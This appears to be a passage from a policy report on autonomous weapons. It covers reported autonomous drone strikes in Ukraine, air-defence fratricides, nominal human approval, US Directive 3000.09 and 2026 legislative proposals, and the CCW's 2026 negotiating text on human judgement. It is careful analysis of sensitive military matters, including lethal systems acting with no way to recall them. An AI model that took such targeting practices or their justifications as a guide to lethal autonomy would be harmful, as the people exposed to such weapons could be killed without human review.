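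After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking permission to be practical. The new rule protected friendly aircraft but left the Patriots largely unable to intercept missiles.

### The drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test two years earlier (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then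 switched to what he called "Terminator mode".

The only limits anyone has described are the area and the number of drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed", so the drones seem to have had no narrower target profile. He also said that the drones had no connection and sent back no video, so nobody could have stopped them. No report names the officer who approved the test or describes what that officer knew about who was in the area.

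There was no video, so it is an inference that the drones killed anyone. Reconnaissance afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Something else could have killed the soldiers, because that part of the front was heavily contested.

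Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called the disclosure the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing a person on its own decision. But every account goes back to one man, whose company makes drones. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. The date is also uncertain. That article puts the test in mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

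The test may well have happened as Kokhanovskyy describes it, but so far his word is the only evidence that the drones acted autonomously. If he is right, they were less restricted than the drone in Case B, which at least looks for a rifle. They came close to the weapon that attacks everything that moves, which experts consider unlawful by nature. Even with good intelligence that only enemy soldiers were there, wounded and surrendering soldiers would have posed the same problem as in Case B.

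### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

More physical evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

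They believe that unidentified Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. There its software was to pick the final target, probably a propane tank, which it had been trained to recognise. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have called it off.

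The drone had no antenna, but it could have been following a programmed route rather than choosing its own target, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. A small Nvidia computer that investigators found inside is better evidence that the drone chose its own target. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say it held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

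The journalists saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. It is fairly well established that Russia was flying drones that nobody could control and that could recognise targets, but it is not known whether this drone had selected a target before it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such software killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's account, she said this would be true if the findings hold up.

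The drone is also a borderline case under the definition. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They did select propane tanks only as a category, but they selected the petrol station itself. If the station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, as some homing missiles do.

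Poor flying, rather than poor target recognition, caused these deaths. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up in time, or seen the people and turned away. But a petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves the enemy's forces, and a drone that reached the station's propane tank could also have killed people. Much of what was wrong with this strike came from the order to send an armed drone there, and better target recognition would not have fixed that.

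### When humans approved the shot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's rules of engagement allowed its captain, Will Rogers, to fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, and it did not answer their radio warnings. Rogers approved the launch of two missiles. He could have refused until the last moment, but he had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of the possible threat, and his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

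The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members looking at its displays reported that it was descending. The Navy's inquiry, which could compare the recorded data with what the crew remembered, suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to misread the displays. The Navy was investigating itself, but the recordings make this one of the better documented cases. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses the airliner and the Patriot shootdowns together in its chapter on the role of the human operator.

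On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier. Task & Purpose reports that it destroyed one as the crew ejected, and that a missile narrowly missed another. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) was malfunctioning. The Navy concluded that the incident was preventable.

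These cases undermine the idea that a human decision before each shot is a reliable safeguard, but they don't show that software would have done better. Aegis had the right altitude for Flight 655, but a system programmed to fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings might still have shot it down.

### Approval in name only

A person can also approve a shot without really judging it. American policy had long required "positive human control" of air-defence weapons such as the Patriot, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. An Army general described the operators' problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

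In Ukraine, the difficulty is the number of targets that humans must validate before anyone fires. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week in drone and camera footage, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" targets they can no longer check, but it includes no measurements of how long validation takes.

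Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. Whether that leaves enough time to review each one depends on how many people share the work. Ten analysts working 40 hours a week would have two minutes for each target, while a hundred would have 20 minutes. Many of the targets may also never be struck, because munitions are scarce. Approval in Ukraine could become nominal at this rate, but the figure doesn't establish that it has.

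In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*).

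Nominal approval weakens the argument that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because no human reviews each target. A commander who spends a morning studying the sector in Case A may exercise more judgement than an analyst who glances at each target for 20 seconds. But the analyst has a picture of the target and could notice an ambulance, which the commander would have to foresee before launch.

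The Cipher Brief also argues that asking for approval can lead to deaths. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy attacking drones without waiting for a human to approve each interception, because a person approving them one at a time during a mass attack would let some drones through. This is also the long-standing argument for Phalanx, and it is strongest when the targets are uncrewed and already approaching.

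### Gaps in the record

These cases can't be used to calculate how often autonomous weapons strike the wrong target. That would require a count of every time forces activated them, including when nothing went wrong, and only the Patriot figures from 2003 come close. A fair comparison with human error is impossible for the same reason. The Vincennes case is famous because 290 people died, but no one has counted how often captains saw a similar radar contact and did not fire.

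Most of the sources also have an interest in what they report. Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, Ukrainian officials are describing an enemy's weapon, and armed forces that investigate their own crews may prefer to blame a faulty transponder. Reports of success are no more reliable. According to Rzeczpospolita, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian systems that choose their own targets had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing civilians. But even he may not know whether civilians died if those systems sent back no video.

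A Small Wars Journal article predicts that this problem will grow, because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or footage, which makes an unlawful strike harder to prove and easier to deny. Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted, which Russia could easily change.

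## Who reviews the weapon and the decision to deploy it?

Before an autonomous weapon strikes, an armed force decides to adopt it, often after years of development, and a commander decides to send it on a particular mission, perhaps after a morning's planning. Lawyers and officials can review both decisions. Review of the weapon is much more developed than review of its deployment, and most of the changes that American officials and legislators made or proposed in 2026 also concern the weapon.

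### The weapons review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

Reviewers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether every use of it would break a general rule, for example because nobody could direct it at a military objective. If it passes, they consider how the armed force intends to use it and may attach conditions. For instance, they could approve the munition in Case A for use only against one type of radar and only away from towns.

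The 1987 commentary limits this duty to the weapon's normal or expected use. A state does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and the protocol gives no outside body the power to check it. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to review their weapons regularly. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

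Autonomy makes the review harder. A lawyer who reviews a new bullet can read a report on the wounds it causes. The lawfulness of the munition in Case A depends on what its software treats as a target, so the lawyer needs test results and somebody who can interpret them. The software can also change after the review. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, therefore requires a legal review when an armed service plans to modify a weapon as well as when it plans to buy one.

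### The commander's lawyer, orders and targeting staff

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", but the commander makes the decision. In Case A, a good adviser would ask how old the reconnaissance is, who lives near the places where a radar might be parked, and whether a munition with a working link is available. The adviser would also ask what else matches the target profile. The test results contain the answer, but the adviser may not have them and couldn't work it out in a morning without them.

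Senior officers can also use rules of engagement to keep some decisions for themselves. They might let the commander in Case A launch munitions over open country but require a general's permission within 5 km of a town. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but may not allow anything the law prohibits.

The most thorough check on an ordinary strike is the targeting procedure. The 2018 edition of American joint targeting doctrine, the latest that the public can read, describes a cycle of six phases:

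1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff identify, investigate and rank possible targets.
3. They compare the weapons that could achieve the desired effect.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them.
5. A unit plans the mission and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the result and recommend whether to strike again.

This works well when the target is known. In the second phase, analysts compile a file on the target and check the target against a list of places that forces must not strike, such as hospitals. In Case A, they have no particular radar to investigate. They can still examine the type of radar, look for protected places in the sector, and estimate the harm a strike would cause where a radar is likely to be parked, but they would be adapting a procedure designed for individual targets.

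The doctrine has a faster sequence for targets that turn up during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Someone still approves the target after it turns up. The munition in Case A performs every step except the assessment, and the approval comes before the search begins.

### Human judgement and testing in Directive 3000.09

The United States also has a policy specifically for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the department replaced it in January 2023. The directive's basic rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

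The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service says people exercise the judgement when they decide to deploy the weapon.

American diplomats defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, since a gun on a warship at sea and a drone on the edge of a town call for different kinds of care. But an official who wanted to reject the drone in Case B could not point to anything in the directive that it violates. The rule also concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it by allowing a commander to exercise judgement, even if the commander then exercises none.

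Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Changes made after the first round of operational testing need their own tests to make sure that critical safety features still work.

A technician who altered the software in Case A a week before the mission would therefore have triggered new testing. The senior officials who had approved the weapon would need to see the modified version only if it differed substantially from the one they approved.

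The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate. Its definition of failure is unusually broad, covering human error, jamming and decoys as well as broken software. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires. It leaves the thresholds to other officials. One might accept the 300 clean trials in Case A, while another might insist on 2,900.

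### Who approves the weapon

Most autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories must pass a senior review twice. Three officials have to approve the weapon each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
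| **Human judgement** | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| **Limits** | The weapon should finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for input | Staff will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| **Testing** | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
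| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A working group prepares the paperwork and advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs the review. If the officials refuse approval, the department cannot develop or field it.

"Fielding" means making the weapon available for operational use, including as a prototype. An American force that wanted to copy the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut could not avoid the review by calling it an experiment, because sending armed drones against enemy soldiers is operational use.

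The munition in Case A would need senior review because it attacks without human supervision. The drone in Case B would also need it. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
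- similarly supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still need legal reviews and testing. The second exemption makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, but it also fits the Patriot, which is meant to hit missiles and so counts as targeting equipment. In 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a US Navy jet with a pilot aboard. An exemption based on intended use cannot account for such errors, so ordinary testing and training have to guard against them.

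The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the four officials in the table asks. The waiver covers the review and its conditions. The armed services must still follow the law of war and have lawyers review their weapons separately.

Congress has made it harder for the department to conceal waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, trace a series of laws that require the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The most recent law requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving its reason and expected duration. They see a gap in these requirements because the department need not tell the committees if it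 later extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

### What the directive asks of the commander

The directive gives the senior officials 14 points to verify, seven at each stage. It has one general sentence for the people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons, or operate them. They must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

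Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must also use a weapon in ways that match its design, testing, operator training and approval. They may not use a weapon that is exempt from senior review in a way that would require it, unless the senior officials approve. Without that approval, for example, a commander could not send a gun cleared to protect a base under supervision out to hunt vehicles unsupervised.

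These duties are valuable because they keep a deployment within the limits of the weapon's approval. But the directive does not require anyone to sign a statement that the sector is suitable, record how old the intelligence is, or set an expiry time. Other orders may require some of this.

### Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, reviewed the first version of the directive in 2013. It welcomed the restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons but objected that the policy was temporary, that officials could waive it, and that it covered only the Defense Department and not, for example, the CIA. The last two objections also apply to the 2023 version. The organisation wants binding law because a department can rewrite its own policy.

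Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for the department, attributes the Pentagon's 2023 update of the directive to new technology, a changed security environment and changes in how the department is organised. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense that one aim was to ensure that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the policy in the same way (*DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023). He added that the approval requirements had not changed.

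That common understanding has not lasted. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. The official may have meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but a reader who took "in the loop" in its usual sense would think Case A impossible.

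Human Rights Watch is right that the directive is easy to change, as events in 2026 showed. Its complaint about waivers is weaker than it was in 2013, since Congress must now be told about each one. Both sides have paid less attention to the sparse rules on the deployment decision, even though the American defence of autonomous weapons depends on that decision.

### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires the department to review the directive every year after that and calls for military AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

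Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, so that an allied country would restrict American use of its bases.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no updated directive seems to have been published, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by. The department may have finished a new version without releasing it, in which case it has to brief the defence committees in Congress.

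### The new targeting doctrine

The department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the public learned of the change only when Bloomberg reporters saw a copy. According to their report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not provide.

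A procedure for reviewing deployments would naturally belong in targeting doctrine, and the revision does expand the material on reducing civilian harm. The reporting does not make clear whether the revision explains how staff should assess a deployment against unknown targets. The chapter about the future is not an order to field anything. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

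### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government. When tests point to low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim approvals. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

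Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed a deputy general counsel from the process, along with a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a review before fielding. The legal adviser of the counter-drone task force now passes completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel. A footnote describes the change as removing references to the post, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain the reason for it.

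Ten days may be enough for the legal review. The period starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so it does not reduce the time for testing, and many counter-drone weapons are simple jammers. Delay is also dangerous if drones are already attacking a base. The risk of a short review is greatest for counter-drone weapons that select targets by themselves. Supervised weapons of this kind that defend a base are exempt from senior review, so the legal review is one of the few checks left.

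Reusing approvals is sensible if the conditions are similar. Suppose testers clear an automatic gun at a desert base where nothing else flies below 300 metres, and a second base faces the same type of drone but lies near a hospital with a helicopter pad. The test data on hitting drones still apply, but the data on avoiding other aircraft may not. The memorandum partly allows for this. According to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use case, and not if a material change creates a new risk. But somebody at the second base has to notice the helicopters and count them as a material change.

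The release adds that existing rules on the operational use of these weapons stay the same. The memorandum therefore speeds up the review of the weapon without changing the review of its deployment.

The pressure for speed will probably grow. Hegseth plans a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command that should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The department wants it to have some of the powers of an armed service. If the command could buy weapons, the same headquarters might develop them, submit them for review and press for their rapid use.

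### The Senate's proposals

Congress could replace parts of the directive with law. It usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but attaches conditions. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must record the data and logic behind its target selection.

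The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would begin to fill the gaps in the historical record.

In Case A, the record-keeping rule would be hard to meet in full. The force can save the target profile and settings before launch, but the munition destroys its memory when it strikes, and jamming prevents it from sending data first. The supervision rule is ambiguous, because a munition with a radio allows supervision by design even if the commander sends it somewhere the radio won't work.

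The committee's draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill is clearer about Case A. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, and to keep a means of deactivating one that misbehaves. But it makes an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to review such a weapon, find it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous supervision, and notify Congress. The exception would then apply unless a defence committee objected within 30 days.

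The munition in Case A might well qualify, because jamming would cut the link between a supervised munition and its operator. The committees would learn about the munition and its intended use months before any commander chose a sector.

Other parts of the Coons–Reed bill are less strict than they appear. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels based on how dangerous a failure would be, not on how much judgement anyone must exercise. An approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". An under secretary could waive the updated legal review, even for more than a year, if forces were deploying the weapon in a real conflict. Lawyers might then skip the update just when the weapon was about to face conditions that no test had reproduced.

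The Senate draft also includes much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The draft would require the department to ensure that weapons are "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility. The word "employed" extends this duty to how a commander uses a weapon, while the directive's main rule concerns only its design.

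Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive, as those that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The directive's wording is "select and engage". Read literally, the bill's "or" covers a missile that only homes in on a target its pilot chose. The drafters presumably did not intend that, since the bill defines semi-autonomous weapons separately, but the two definitions overlap.

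### The House's proposals

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence act defers more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require the new policy to preserve human command responsibility. Basumallik and colleagues quote a requirement for procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. This rule is modest, but it bears directly on deployment because a named person would be responsible for the decision.

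The House committee would also extend the directive to software that helps to plan missions and develop targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would fill a gap, because if one program recommends the sector in Case A and another searches it, a review of the munition alone covers only the search.

A separate House bill, from two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. It would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

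Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and a commander's decision to deploy might count as oversight. The verification rule is stricter and would probably prohibit the deployment in Case B, because the software picks out a person during the flight and nobody is there to check. The rule might not cover the munition in Case A if its software only compares radio pulses with a stored pattern, which few people would call AI.

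### Where the legislation stands

None of these proposals is law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. The Senate bill had not moved by mid-November, when staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. No compromise text seems to be public as of early December. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills lapse.

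Even then, the Senate's ideas might return in a new bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate draft, is in line to chair the Senate committee. A new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the weapon's reviewers cannot know

Even a perfect weapons review leaves out the facts that determine whether a particular strike is proportionate. Reviewers can measure how far the munition's fragments fly, but they cannot know that a family lives in a certain farmhouse or that 30 aircraft need to cross the sector at three o'clock.

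A review also depends on assumptions that may no longer hold when a commander uses the weapon. Suppose the reviewers in Case A accepted the 300 clean trials because they expected the munition to pass about five harmless look-alikes on a mission, but the commander's sector has 50. The munition has not changed and its approval is still valid, but the risk of a false strike may be eight times what the reviewers assumed.

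The directive partly addresses this. A modified weapon must return for senior review if its intended surroundings or targets change substantially, and combatant commanders must stay within the existing approval. Both rules work only if the approval records the conditions it was based on and the commander's staff can read that record. With the Patriot, the Army's test results never reached the people who trained the crews. A useful approval for the munition would state how many look-alikes the reviewers assumed, so that an intelligence officer could compare that number with the number in the sector.

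These reviews can also miss the cumulative risk of repeated use. With the farmhouses in Case A, the expected number of deaths was 0.05 per mission, which a lawyer could reasonably accept each time. If a force flies 200 such missions in a campaign, the expected total is ten deaths. The weapon's reviewers did not know how many missions there would be, and each commander's adviser sees only one. Someone at a higher headquarters has to track the total and ask whether it is still acceptable.

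The commander's review cannot make up for a poor weapons review either. An adviser with an hour can check a map and ask for a new reconnaissance flight, but cannot run hundreds of trials. In Case B, testers might establish that the drone almost never mistakes a tool for a rifle, and the senior officials might approve it for places where only fighters remain. The commander's staff would still have to find out whether only fighters remained on this strip that afternoon.

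## What do states accept as enough human judgement?

The American rule requiring "appropriate" human judgement applies only to American forces. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what an international rule should require, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its parties agreed on a text that requires human judgement over autonomous weapons, but they still disagree about whether a commander can exercise all of that judgement before launch.

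### A forum where any party can block

The CCW's parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, which speak for their states. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recalled in the United Nations' automatic transcripts of the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The elements could become a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing.

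The group works by consensus, so any party can block a text, even one that most parties support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that wanted to negotiate binding rules by early September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Because of the consensus rule, the agreed wording shows what the most reluctant governments would tolerate.

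The group adopted its text on the night of 4 September. The text is useful as evidence of what governments can all accept and as a draft for whatever comes next. It is not a treaty, as the French delegation reminded the others on 3 September, and it creates no new obligations.

### Which weapons the text covers

Negotiators first had to decide whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has chosen its target in advance. They agreed to exclude weapons whose users have determined a specific target or a specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair stated for the record, hours before adoption, that a formation the personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a category within which the weapon selects what to strike does not. This is close to the American directive's rule. The weapons in Cases A and B are both autonomous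 by the chair's test.

Earlier that week, the Norwegian delegation had suggested a stricter test than the one in the chair's explanation, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The delegation took "a specific group" to mean targets that belong together in space and time, such as a convoy on one road. On that view, drones sent against a tank formation would probably become autonomous weapons if the tanks scattered and the drones pursued them one by one.

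### Does a decision at launch satisfy it?

The chair's summary a week later said the adopted text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that forces comply with the law, describes how humans exercise them, and lists measures for doing so. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a requirement to approve each strike.

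States spent much of the last week debating word order. Belgium recalled that many states had first asked for "meaningful human control" and had already settled for "human judgement and control". Israel objected that this phrase could suggest continuing human control over the weapon, and preferred "control and human judgement". Pakistan replied that if only the judgement is explicitly human, someone could argue that a machine may control itself. Israel's preferred order prevailed.

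The draft that delegations discussed on 1 September came close to endorsing advance approval. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the draft said that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon will comply with international humanitarian law. The commander in Case A makes that determination before launch. Norway objected that the sentence seemed to treat a decision before activation as enough in every case, when it is enough only in some.

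The chair revised the draft on 3 September and took the disputed paragraphs to an informal meeting that evening. The next day Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the text does not require constant direct control, and a weapon may act on its own "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The chair asked whether anyone else wanted to comment, and nobody did. This silence is weak evidence of agreement because it came on the last evening of a three-year negotiation, but Norway and Pakistan had also accepted that control need not be constant.

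So a commander's decision at launch can satisfy the text in some circumstances. Governments did not agree on which ones.

### Four measures of control

The draft of 1 September listed four measures, which in simplified form are:

- Forces use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation.
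- The weapon's mission parameters cannot change substantially unless a human makes or authorises the change.
- Humans can deactivate or neutralise the weapon in good time.

The commander in Case A can meet the first three. The fourth is doubtful, because the munition destroys itself after two hours but nobody can switch it off before then.

Delegations disagreed about whether these measures are duties. The ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details vary. Canada, Israel and Australia saw them as tools that a state may or may not need in a given case. Norway praised the chair's wording as clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped get the text adopted, but a commander who ignores a measure can say that it was never required.

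The third measure matters most for advance approval, because a weapon that changes its own mission may go beyond what the commander approved. Israel wanted to rule out only changes that would violate IHL. Suppose the munition in Case A finds no radar and extends its search by 5 km. Under the draft, a human would have to authorise the extension if it was a substantial change. Under Israel's wording, the munition could extend its search without authorisation as long as the result was lawful, even though nobody had checked who lived in the extra area. Belgium, by contrast, worried that "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer, and asked for the words "a human operating the system".

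### What negotiators removed

The July draft required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Mexico still welcomed three of these terms on 2 September, as recorded in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows the chair acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL. He kept the paragraph because many other delegations valued it, and added explanations.

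None of the four terms remained in the adopted text. Human Rights Watch reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The Cypriot outlet Politis, summarising a Washington Post investigation, also says that the two countries pressed for changes. Austria later complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

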